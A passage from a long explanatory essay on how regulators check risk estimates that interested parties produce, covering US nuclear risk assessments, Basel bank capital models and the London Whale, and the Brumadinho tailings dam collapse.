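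The NRA had never run the calculation itself. On November 24 an opposition member of parliament, Kotaro Tatsumi, told Yamanaka that Chubu's staff had feared such a cross-check more than anything. Citing the committee, he added that some of the cheating would not have happened if the agency had run cross-checks. *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026), published in Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of Tatsumi's Communist Party, reports that Yamanaka refused to run them and was instead considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable.

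Traceability would help, because an operator would find it hard to justify a log of 30,000 simulations run to produce 20 waves, and checking the log would take the regulator much less work than repeating the analysis. But an operator could run the search elsewhere and log only the final 20. A regulator that generated its own 20 waves from the same assumptions would have a good chance of noticing that the operator's were too weak, at least if the operator had chosen very weak ones.

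### The US Reactor Safety Study

The United States also began with a study commissioned by an interested party. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study reactor accidents. Congress split the agency before the team finished, so the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version, known as the Reactor Safety Study or WASH-1400, in October 1975.

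The team examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and multiplied the probabilities along chains of failures. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation and that most melts would kill few people or none. The executive summary put the yearly chance that any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. That comparison covered deaths soon after an accident and left out the cancers that would appear years later.

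Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The Lewis group reported in September 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that their error bounds, about a factor of five in either direction, were "greatly understated".

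One reason was the treatment of failures with a common cause. The two pumps in the invented chemical plant would fail together in 1 year out of 5,000 if they were independent, and in 1 year out of 100 if every failure of the main pump also stopped the backup. When the Rasmussen team didn't know how strongly two failures were connected, it often took the geometric mean of the two extremes:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{5000} \times \frac{1}{100}} \approx \frac{1}{707}$$

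This compromise looks reasonable but has no evidence behind it, and the Lewis group criticised it as arbitrary. The true value could lie anywhere between the extremes, which differ by a factor of 50 for just one pair of pumps. The group also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled many of the plant's safety systems.

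The Lewis group criticized the executive summary most harshly, because it considered the summary a poor description of the report and open to misuse. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The main report had warned that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that regulators then worried about.

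### How the NRC checks an operator's figure

American operators now have probabilistic risk assessments of their plants. In 1988 the NRC asked all of them to search for weaknesses, and nearly all chose this method. An operator that wants to change its licence, for example to test a pump less often, can use the assessment to argue that the added risk is small. The checking then goes roughly as follows:

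1. **Peer review.** A team of engineers from other utilities, reactor makers and consulting firms compares the assessment with a published technical standard. They list its faults, and the operator has to fix each one or explain why it doesn't matter.
2. **Review by NRC staff.** The operator sends the NRC its results and the unresolved faults. The full model normally stays with the operator, but staff can ask questions and inspect it.
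3. **Comparison with the NRC's own model.** Idaho National Laboratory maintains Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models of the operating US plants for the NRC. Staff can run the same case in the SPAR model and ask about any large difference.

The SPAR models matter most after something has gone wrong. Take an invented plant with a normal core-damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year. Inspectors discover that a backup generator was broken for 30 days. An NRC analyst marks the generator as failed in the model, and the frequency rises to 30 in 100,000 per year. The extra risk is

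$$(30 - 2) \times 10^{-5} \times \frac{30}{365} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

The NRC grades such findings by colour. Below 1 in a million is green, up to 1 in 100,000 is white, up to 1 in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. This one would be yellow, and the operator would face extra inspections. Operators often arrive at a lower number with their own models and can argue for it at a meeting with the NRC, but the regulator decides.

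The NRC's use of its own models is a big improvement on accepting the operator's number, but those models are not completely independent of the operator's. The NRC builds them from plant documents that the operator supplies, and has adjusted them after comparing them with operators' own assessments. Much of the failure data also comes from operators' reports. If everyone in the industry overlooks the same danger, both models will probably leave it out. The peer reviewers know the subject well, but they work for the same industry and may have their own plants reviewed by the people they are judging.

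A SPAR model would not have revealed the problem with Chubu's earthquake estimates either, because it takes the strength of earthquakes at a site as an input and calculates what the shaking would do to the plant. The regulator needs a separate check on that input. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered every US operator to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards, and NRC staff made their own earthquake calculations to compare with the results. The staff's calculations are close to the cross-check that Yamanaka declined to do.

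The NRC publishes the colour of each serious finding with a letter explaining it, and yearly reviews of events that brought a plant closer to core damage. Applications to change a licence usually include the plant's total core-damage frequency and the peer reviewers' open findings. The SPAR models are not public, because the NRC worries that they would show a saboteur which equipment to attack. Operators' full models are not public either, so an outsider can read both sides' conclusions in a dispute but can't rerun the calculation.

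### Core damage in theory and in practice

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and the total is now around 20,000. At the Rasmussen team's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about one by now. The actual number depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors, to March 2011 | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
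| Accidents, to March 2011 | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Accidents, to the present | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Accidents in the US only | 1 | about 4,500 | 1 in 4,500 |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, but the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so counting them as separate events overstates the evidence. Stopping the count in March 2011 also overstates it, because the measured accident rate is highest immediately after an accident. The table understates the number of accidents by leaving out partial melts at early or unusual reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

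Researchers have differed widely on which accidents to count. In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted only accidents with a very large release of radiation. That gave them four reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or a rate of 1 in 3,625 reactor-years. They rounded this to 1 in 5,000 and noted that it was still 200 times the rate the NRC had estimated in 1990 for such releases. Defenders of the industry would exclude Chernobyl, because they say no Western country would have licensed its design. They also point out that many assessments cover only equipment failures inside the plant and were never meant to include tsunamis.

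Excluding Chernobyl is reasonable for someone asking about an American reactor. But making such exclusions after each accident is risky, because every accident has some special cause, and removing them one at a time will eventually leave no accidents in the record. The point about tsunamis is correct but doesn't help the operators much, because people living near a plant need to know the total risk, and a figure that omits floods doesn't give it.

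If core melts happen at random at the Rasmussen estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about 8%. The three accidents are some evidence against the estimate, but they are too few to refute it, because the 95% confidence interval for the rate, about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, includes it. The American record alone is even less informative, since the same rate gives about a 20% chance of at least one melt in 4,500 reactor-years.

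Operators of US plants now commonly estimate the chance of core damage at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The operating record is too short to test the lower end of that range well, and it provides almost no test of the estimates for newer designs. Westinghouse has claimed a core-damage frequency of about 1 in 2 million per year for its AP1000 reactor. By the rule of three, supporting that claim from experience alone would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident, or roughly 14,000 years of running all the world's present reactors.

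## Banks: risk models that set their owners' capital

A bank's risk estimates can affect its costs even more directly than a nuclear utility's do. Under the international Basel rules, a large bank can use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold, so a lower risk estimate saves it money. Outsiders can also check a bank's estimates much more easily, because trading losses and loan defaults are far more common than core melts.

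Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. When the bank loses money, the shareholders bear the loss first. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators want them to, partly because governments often rescue failing banks, so others pay some of the cost. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the main economies, agrees on minimum capital levels that its members write into national law.

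The Basel Committee's first agreement, in 1988, put loans into a few broad categories with a fixed capital charge for each. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that this encouraged banks to pick the riskier loans in each category, which paid more interest for the same capital. The Committee later let banks use their own models, first for trading and then for loans.

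### How a lower estimate saves money

Banks usually measure trading risk by value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a given small probability over a given period. A portfolio with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million should lose more than $10 million on about 1 trading day in 100.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, give the capital requirement that applied to trading in the 2000s:

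$$C = \max\left(\text{VaR}_{\text{yesterday}},\ k \times \text{average VaR over the past 60 days}\right)$$

The VaR in this formula covers ten days, and banks typically get it by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. The multiplier *k* starts at 3.

In an invented example, a bank's portfolio has daily results that follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million. It loses more than $23.3 million (2.33 standard deviations) on 1 day in 100, so that is its one-day VaR. The ten-day VaR is $73.7 million, and the bank has to hold three times that, or about $221 million. If the bank's analysts instead put the standard deviation at $8 million, perhaps because they included more data from calm years, the requirement falls by $44 million to $177 million, even though the bank hasn't sold anything.

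The real sums are larger. Begley and colleagues calculated that this charge averaged $1.7 billion in 2008 at the banks they studied, only about 4% of the banks' core capital but equal to about half of their dividends.

### The backtest and its penalty

Regulators check VaR by backtesting. They count the days on which the bank lost more than its VaR, known as exceptions. An accurate 99% model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, which is roughly a year. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones, and the multiplier depends on the zone:

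| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

A bank in the yellow zone has to convince its regulator that the model is sound. In the red zone, the regulator can stop the bank from using the model.

The test works fairly well. An accurate model would fall outside the green zone by chance about 11% of the time. The bank that assumed a standard deviation of $8 million would report a one-day VaR of $18.6 million and lose more than that on about 3% of days, or eight times a year, so it would have only about an 11% chance of staying in the green zone.

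The capital penalty is much less effective. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75, which increases the bank's requirement from $177 million to $221 million, the amount an honest bank would have held from the start. A bank that understated its VaR by more than 25% would hold less capital than an honest bank even at the highest multiplier. The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), apply multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00 to a different measure of risk, but the highest is still only a third above the lowest.

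So a bank has more to fear from the extra scrutiny and from losing its model than from the multiplier. The penalty also comes months after the saving. A bank that is short of capital today may gladly accept a later penalty for a saving now, since it might be able to raise money more cheaply by the time the regulator acts.

### Why a backtest can't check a rare disaster

A 99% VaR is the daily loss a bank expects to exceed on about one trading day in 100, so a year provides enough data for a rough test. But if a bank claims that it would suffer a ruinous loss only once in 10,000 years, then by the rule of three it would need about 30,000 years without one to support the claim from its record alone.

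A good VaR record is weak evidence that a portfolio is safe, because VaR doesn't measure how large losses beyond the threshold could be. Two portfolios could both have a VaR of $20 million and pass the backtest for years, even though in a crash one would lose $25 million and the other, which sells insurance against crashes, would lose $2 billion.

In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing market moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If markets followed a bell curve, one such day would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. The bell curve plainly underestimated how often extreme days occur, although a model with that flaw can still be reasonably accurate about ordinary days.

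### Under-reporting when capital is scarce

If a bank takes more risk, its VaR should rise, but it should still have an exception on only 1 day in 100. Begley and colleagues used this to distinguish risky banks from banks that under-reported their risk. Using 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, they compared each bank's capital at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter.

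An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks' average of 0.54 was close to this, but the rate varied widely over time. Banks overstated their risk from 2002 to 2006, when they had 0.09 exceptions per quarter, and understated it during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when they had 1.52. After the crisis they overstated it again, with 0.15 per quarter.

When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%, the same as in the invented portfolio. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

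Bad models at some banks could be an innocent explanation for the result, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in skill, and controlled for conditions that affected every bank in a given quarter. A bank's model could still have gone out of date just as the bank was losing capital, as one would expect if the crisis took it by surprise. To test this, they excluded 2007, the year the models were most out of date, and separately controlled for each bank's recent exceptions, and the result held in both tests.

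A bank already in the yellow zone is under scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks heading for the yellow zone had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks expected to stay green. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the yellow group contained only 24 observations and a bank with a bad model would also tend to have many exceptions in both quarters. Comparing only banks close to the border between the green and yellow zones reduces the second problem, and the figures were still 2.48 and 0.50.

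A more serious limitation is that when Begley and colleagues excluded the whole crisis, their main result was no longer distinguishable from zero after the same adjustments for bank and quarter. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few years when capital was unusually scarce and models were unusually bad. But there is some evidence of how banks could have understated their risk. The VaR of banks with little capital responded less to recent market volatility, and Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that such banks choose less conservative modelling methods.

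### Different estimates for the same borrower

For loans, the main input to a bank's model is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within the next year. The higher it is, the more capital the bank must hold against the loan. Large companies often borrow from several banks at once, and since the probability describes the company, the banks should arrive at similar figures.

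*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used a US government register of large shared loans to test whether banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates. It covered 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013, and compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. A main capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated default probability 0.07 percentage points lower on average, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%.

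Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations:

- **Attitude to risk.** A bold bank might choose to hold little capital and also take a sunny view of its borrowers. But the pattern also appeared within the same bank as its capital rose and fell.
- **Poor skill.** They argue that incompetence would make estimates inaccurate rather than low. This isn't entirely convincing, since a bad model can be wrong in the same direction every time.
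- **Learning from losses.** A bank that has just lost money should become more pessimistic about its borrowers, so learning would produce the opposite pattern.
- **Selective lending.** A bank might lend mainly to companies that it rates more highly than other banks do. Yet the link was at least as strong for banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which had other reasons to take part.

The link was also stronger for privately owned borrowers, where there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against. When banks had little capital, their estimates explained less of the interest rates they charged. This suggests that they left some of what they knew about their borrowers out of the figures they gave to regulators.

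The study compares banks with one another rather than with actual defaults, so it can't show which banks were right. Some were still in a trial period, when their models did not yet set their official capital, although the banks could already see what the models would save them. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found wide disagreement about shared loans at nine large US banks, but only a few gave consistently high or low estimates, so the problem may be concentrated in a minority of banks.

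### German loans before and after the models counted

Behn and colleagues had the best opportunity to isolate the effect of the incentive. Germany began letting banks use their own risk models to set capital requirements for loans in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied to do so. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as regulators approved each model. So for several years, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its probability of default, while the estimate affected capital requirements at only one of them.

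For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not. The difference reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also found that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks did not underestimate default rates in this way for loans still under the old rules.

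The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery, so unexpected economic conditions are a poor explanation for it. Regulators approved the best-tested models first, so the gap did not arise because banks started with their worst ones. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk, so they seem to have known that these loans were at least as risky as the others. The interest rates were a more accurate guide to risk than the estimates the regulator received.

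There is little sign of the kind of cheating that went on at Hamaoka. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't drop. But for loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that the models became less accurate once money depended on the results, perhaps because bank staff had less reason to record bad news that didn't appear in a borrower's accounts. They say their findings are not about outright fraud.

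### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades made in London. The loss led to a Senate investigation and an internal review that described in detail how the bank had arrived at a particular risk estimate, which statistical studies can't show.

The Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. Competitors called one of its traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because he held such large positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when companies default. In January 2012 the office's VaR rose so much that it pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. Managers temporarily raised the limit and rushed the approval of a new VaR model, which a specialist in the same office had developed. Between Friday, January 27, and Monday, January 30, the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million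 to $66 million. The traders now had room under the limit, and their portfolio roughly tripled that quarter.

The internal review found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility.

The spreadsheet error looks like a genuine mistake, but the bank's interests help to explain why it survived. The office was under pressure to reduce the capital its portfolio required, and it expected the new model to produce a lower figure. The error halved the VaR, which fit that expectation. If it had doubled the VaR instead, the office would have been far over its limit and someone would have checked the spreadsheet immediately. Honest mistakes can therefore bias the result, even when they occur in both directions, if people look hard only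 for the ones that cost them money.

JPMorgan's first-quarter results, published on April 13, gave the office's average VaR as $67 million and did not mention the change of model. On May 10 the bank went back to the old model, restated the figure as $129 million, and disclosed that it had lost about $2 billion so far. US securities rules require a company that makes a material change to its market-risk model to explain the change and provide comparable figures. Publishing both figures in April would have shown investors that the risk had only appeared to fall.

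In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to US and British regulators and admitted that it had broken securities law. It paid the US derivatives regulator another $100 million that October, and in 2015 it settled with shareholders for $150 million. Together these came to a little under a fifth of the trading loss. The cases also covered weak controls and traders who had overvalued their positions, so the amount due to the VaR figure alone can't be separated out.

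### Limiting what an estimate can earn

In 2017 the Basel Committee adopted a rule, known as the output floor, that makes low estimates less profitable and doesn't depend on regulators detecting them. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard method. It must use its own result or 72.5% of the standard one, whichever is higher.

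A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard method and must hold capital equal to 8% of that total, or €8 billion. If its own models put the total at €60 billion, it would need €4.8 billion without the floor. The floor, 72.5% of the standard total, raises this to €5.8 billion. Model estimates below €72.5 billion therefore don't reduce the bank's capital requirement any further.

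A bank whose honest estimate would match the standard method can understate its capital requirement by up to 27.5% before the floor has any effect. The difference of 12.5% to 17.5% that Behn and colleagues found for the same borrowers would fit within that margin, but the overall shortfall they calculated would exceed it, because the banks held only about 57% of the capital warranted by actual defaults.

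Banks object that the floor ignores good information. A lender with very safe mortgages may have decades of records to prove it, and the floor can make it hold capital as if they were riskier. If it then swaps some of them for riskier loans that pay more interest and fall into the same standard category, its requirement stays the same. The Committee first allowed models to solve this problem. The drawback is real, and it is greatest for the most careful banks. But the regulator usually can't tell a careful bank from one whose model understates its risk, and the floor still lets a bank hold over a quarter less capital than the standard approach would require.

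Comparing banks would discard less information. Begley and colleagues suggest that regulators look for banks with far more exceptions than their competitors in the same quarter, since a market shock should cause exceptions at all of them. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank that expects such comparisons may report what it thinks the others will report. They also argue that the expected punishment for a false estimate has to exceed the cost of an honest one, which the capital multiplier does not achieve.

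Regulators are phasing in the floor slowly. The EU introduced it at 50% in January 2025 and raised it to 55% for 2026. It is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions lasting until the end of 2032. The UK has postponed its version until January 2027, when it is to start at 60%, and also plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

The US already had a stricter floor for loans. Under a 2010 law, the largest banks must meet the standard capital requirement in full, so their own loan models can raise the requirement but not lower it. In 2023 regulators proposed to stop using banks' own loan models. The banks campaigned hard against the plan, which would have raised the largest banks' requirements by an estimated 16%, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would rewrite the proposal. The 2010 floor restrains trading models much less, because the standard calculation also uses a bank's own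 value-at-risk (VaR) estimate.

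## The Brumadinho dam: a failure probability inside the company and a stability certificate outside

Banks write their own risk models, but a Brazilian mining company needed an outside engineer, whom it chose and paid, to sign a declaration that its waste dam was stable. The company had to submit a declaration to the National Mining Agency twice a year or stop operating the dam, as Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains.

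Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, owned such a dam at its Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho, in the state of Minas Gerais. Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026) reports that the dam dated from 1976, that Vale acquired it in 2001, and that it was 86 metres high and 720 metres long at the top. It held tailings, the wet waste left from processing ore. Its builders used the cheap "upstream" method, in which each new layer of the wall rests partly on tailings already in the reservoir. Vale stopped adding waste in 2016.

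The dam collapsed at 12:28 on January 25, 2019, and released about 12 million cubic metres of mud. Vale's canteen and offices stood just below the dam. The official death toll is 270, but the victims' families count 272 because two of the women who died were pregnant, according to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026).

### Liquefaction and the factor of safety

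Engineers describe a slope's margin by its factor of safety, the strength of the ground along the likeliest surface of failure divided by the stress acting on it. The slope fails if the factor drops below 1. Loose tailings get most of their strength from friction between the grains, and water pressure in the gaps reduces that friction by pushing the grains apart. In simplified form,

$$FS = \frac{(\sigma - u)\tan\varphi}{\tau}$$

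where σ is the pressure of the material above, *u* is the water pressure, φ is the angle that describes friction between the grains, and τ is the stress.

In a hypothetical dam, σ is 500 kilopascals, *u* is 200, tan φ is 0.7 and τ is 140, which gives a factor of safety of 1.5. If something disturbs the tailings, the loose grains start to pack more tightly and squeeze the water between them. If the water can't escape fast enough, its pressure rises. If *u* reaches 400 kilopascals, the factor falls to 0.5 and the tailings flow like a liquid. Engineers call this static liquefaction when no earthquake causes it.

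Engineers calculate a drained factor of safety, which assumes the water has time to escape, and an undrained factor, which assumes it doesn't. At Brumadinho the drained factor was about 1.6, which looked comfortable, but the undrained factor was barely above 1.

A panel of four engineers, hired by Vale's lawyers, concluded in December 2019 that static liquefaction had destroyed the dam. They blamed slow deformation and heavy rain, and said the instruments had given no warning. In 2021 a Barcelona research institute, working for federal prosecutors, found that drilling into the dam on the day of the collapse could have triggered it, a cause the panel had rejected. Both studies identified liquefaction as the mechanism, and the dam was so close to failure that a small disturbance could set it off.

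### What Vale calculated and what it published

| | Inside Vale and its consultants | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 1 in 5,000 per year, against a limit of 1 in 10,000 | No figure |
| Undrained factor of safety | 1.06, later 1.09, against a usual minimum of 1.3 | "Stable" |

An internal Vale study dated October 3, 2018, which Reuters described shortly after the collapse, put the dam's annual chance of failure at twice the company's own limit of 1 in 10,000. It placed the dam in an "attention zone" and estimated that a failure could kill more than 100 people and cost Vale $1.5 billion. According to a 2017 document, the chief executive and the board should be told about any structure above the limit.

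At those figures, the expected cost of a collapse was only $300,000 a year (1/5,000 × $1.5 billion). The mine produced about 2% of Vale's iron ore, so closing it would have cost more than $300,000 a day in lost sales. An honest internal estimate could therefore have given Vale little financial reason to close the mine. The $1.5 billion estimate was also far too low, since Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) in a settlement with the state.

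The internal probability may well have been too low as well. Suppose the true strength of the tailings follows a bell curve around the engineers' estimate, with a standard deviation of 10%. With a calculated safety factor of 1.3, the chance that the true factor is below 1 is about 1%. With a calculated factor of 1.09, it is about 20%. This isn't a yearly failure rate, and the fact that the dam had already stood for decades counts in its favour, but a margin that thin is hard to reconcile with an estimate of one failure in 5,000 years.

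Investors saw neither figure. Vale told them in its sustainability reports that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that outside auditors had certified all its dams as stable.

### Finding an engineer who would sign

In 2017 Vale hired two firms to study the risk of liquefaction at its dams: Potamos, a Brazilian engineering consultancy, and the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Potamos calculated an undrained safety factor of 1.06 for the Brumadinho dam. It considered 1.3 the minimum and would not certify the dam, so Vale gave the safety review to TÜV SÜD.

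TÜV SÜD's engineers had the same problem. In May 2018 one of them wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of 1.3. He said that, strictly speaking, they could not sign, and the mine would then have to stop at once. He expected Vale to "throw us against the wall" and ask whether they would sign anyway. According to the victims' lawsuit, staff messages from the same month expressed worry about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify some of its structures (Estado de Minas, *Caso Brumadinho*, 2026).

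TÜV SÜD signed the stability certificate in June, with a calculated factor of safety of 1.09. Days earlier, workers installing a drain to lower the water level had caused a leak in the dam, and Vale had stopped installing the drains. In September a third firm, Tractebel, declined to certify the dam, according to prosecutors, and TÜV SÜD signed a second certificate.

A company that can keep asking engineers to declare a dam stable will usually find one willing to sign. If each engineer has a 30% chance of approving a doubtful dam, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of three will approve it is 66%. The regulator receives only the signed declaration, much as Japan's nuclear regulator saw only the earthquake waves that Chubu had chosen.

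Engineers were much less willing to certify dams after the collapse. Police arrested two of TÜV SÜD's engineers within days, and when the next stability declarations were due at the end of March 2019, Vale could not get them for 17 of its dams and dykes. The regulator had also tightened its rules, so fear of prison may not explain every refusal, and some engineers may have become too cautious. But so many structures are unlikely to have deteriorated in six months. Experiments can isolate the effect of an auditor's pay much better than this episode can.

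### The defence

Vale said that the attention zone did not mean imminent danger and that qualified specialists had certified the dam. This defence is partly fair, since a dam with a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of failure will almost certainly survive the year, and a company with hundreds of dams will usually have a few above any strict limit. However, Vale had set the limit itself, and it did not indicate in its public statements that some of its dams exceeded it.

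TÜV SÜD says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary signed the declarations, that they followed Brazilian law, and that nobody has proved the declarations caused the collapse. Brazil's engineering standard set a minimum of 1.5 for the drained factor of safety but did leave the undrained minimum to the engineer's judgement. This may be a good legal defence, but it is less convincing as engineering, because TÜV SÜD's own staff had treated 1.3 as the undrained minimum before they signed with a factor of 1.09.

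The company also points out that Brazilian authorities inspected the dam two months before the collapse and raised no concerns, but an inspection that depends on the operator's records is weak support for the operator's estimate. In November 2019 the National Mining Agency concluded that Vale had withheld information about problems at the dam, including trouble with the drains in June 2018. The agency said it could have ordered emergency measures if Vale had reported the problems.

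### The American settlement

Vale's shares trade in New York, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act on what the company had told investors, and it sued in April 2022. The SEC (2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates since 2016, and of raising over $1 billion from bond investors while hiding the risk. It also said the collapse had cut Vale's market value by more than $4 billion. Vale denied the allegations, including the claim that its filings broke US law, as Prentice (2022) reported for Reuters.

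In March 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million, made up of a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest (SEC, 2023). The total was about 1.4% of the loss in market value. The court entered its final judgment on April 11. Vale consented to it without admitting or denying the allegations, according to NYU SEED's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Vales S.A* (2023).

The SEC also agreed not to oppose the dismissal of every claim that Vale had acted with fraudulent or reckless intent, which Vale emphasised in its announcement. So no court decided whether the certificates were fraudulent or whether Vale's managers believed the dam was safe. The dropped claims don't clear the company, since parties settle for many reasons. But the SEC ended the case without proving that anyone had lied, even though there was much more written evidence of a gap between internal and public figures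 at Vale than at NASA.

### The cases still open

In January 2020 prosecutors in Minas Gerais charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. A long dispute over whether state or federal courts should hear the case delayed the hearings until February 23, 2026, with 76 sessions planned up to May 17, 2027. The individual defendants deny the charges, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Brasilien* (2026). After the hearings, a judge has to decide whether to send the homicide charges to a jury.

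The best-known defendant is Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time. A federal court dropped him from the case in March 2024 for lack of evidence. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Justice voted 3 to 2 to reinstate him. Gazeta's *STJ tem maioria para que ex-CEO da Vale volte à condição* reports that one judge in the majority cited an allegation that Schvartsman had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous warning about the company's dams. A dissenting judge replied that Vale had more than 500 dams, and that its chief executive would need "omniscience" to check raw data on each. Schvartsman's lawyers say he ordered extra audits and strengthened the technical staff.

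The dissenting judge's point about raw data is reasonable, but a chief executive doesn't need raw data if the company has a rule for reporting its most dangerous dams to him, as Vale's 2017 document described. The trial may settle the more important question of whether the warning reached him.

In Germany, 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims and two Brazilian towns are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million in a Munich civil court, which is applying Brazilian law. On December 2, 2026, the court began questioning engineers about what they had known. The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff presented their concerns to a German engineer before TÜV SÜD decided to certify the dam. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP*, one of the Brazilian engineers testified that he hadn't discussed technical questions with his German colleague. He has a stake in the answer because he is also a defendant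 in Brazil. Último Segundo expects a decision in 2027. *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, by the human rights group ECCHR, complains that Munich prosecutors, who have a separate criminal complaint, still haven't charged anyone.

The 2021 settlement hasn't ended the argument over compensation in Brazil either. State prosecutors say it did not cover ongoing harm (Ferreira, 2026, *MPMG vai ao STJ contra suspensão de auxílio da Vale em Brumadinho*). On November 23, 2026, the president of the Supreme Court released new emergency payments to people affected by the collapse, while Vale continued to contest the order to fund them (Mendes, 2026, *Fachin suspende decisão do STJ e libera benefício a vítimas de Brumadinho*).

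### What mining companies now disclose

Investors acted before the courts did. In April 2019 the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds, backed by other large investors, wrote to hundreds of mining, oil and gas companies. They asked each company to publish answers, signed by its chief executive or chairman, to 20 questions about every tailings dam it owned. The questions covered the dam's location, height, volume, construction method, likely consequences of failure, and latest independent review.

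None of the questions asks for a probability of failure or a factor of safety, but one asks whether the dam has ever failed to be certified as stable, or had notable stability concerns, even if an engineer later certified it. Vale could not have answered that honestly about Brumadinho without mentioning Potamos. This question does the most to expose a company that changes engineers until one will sign, although the company still writes the answer.

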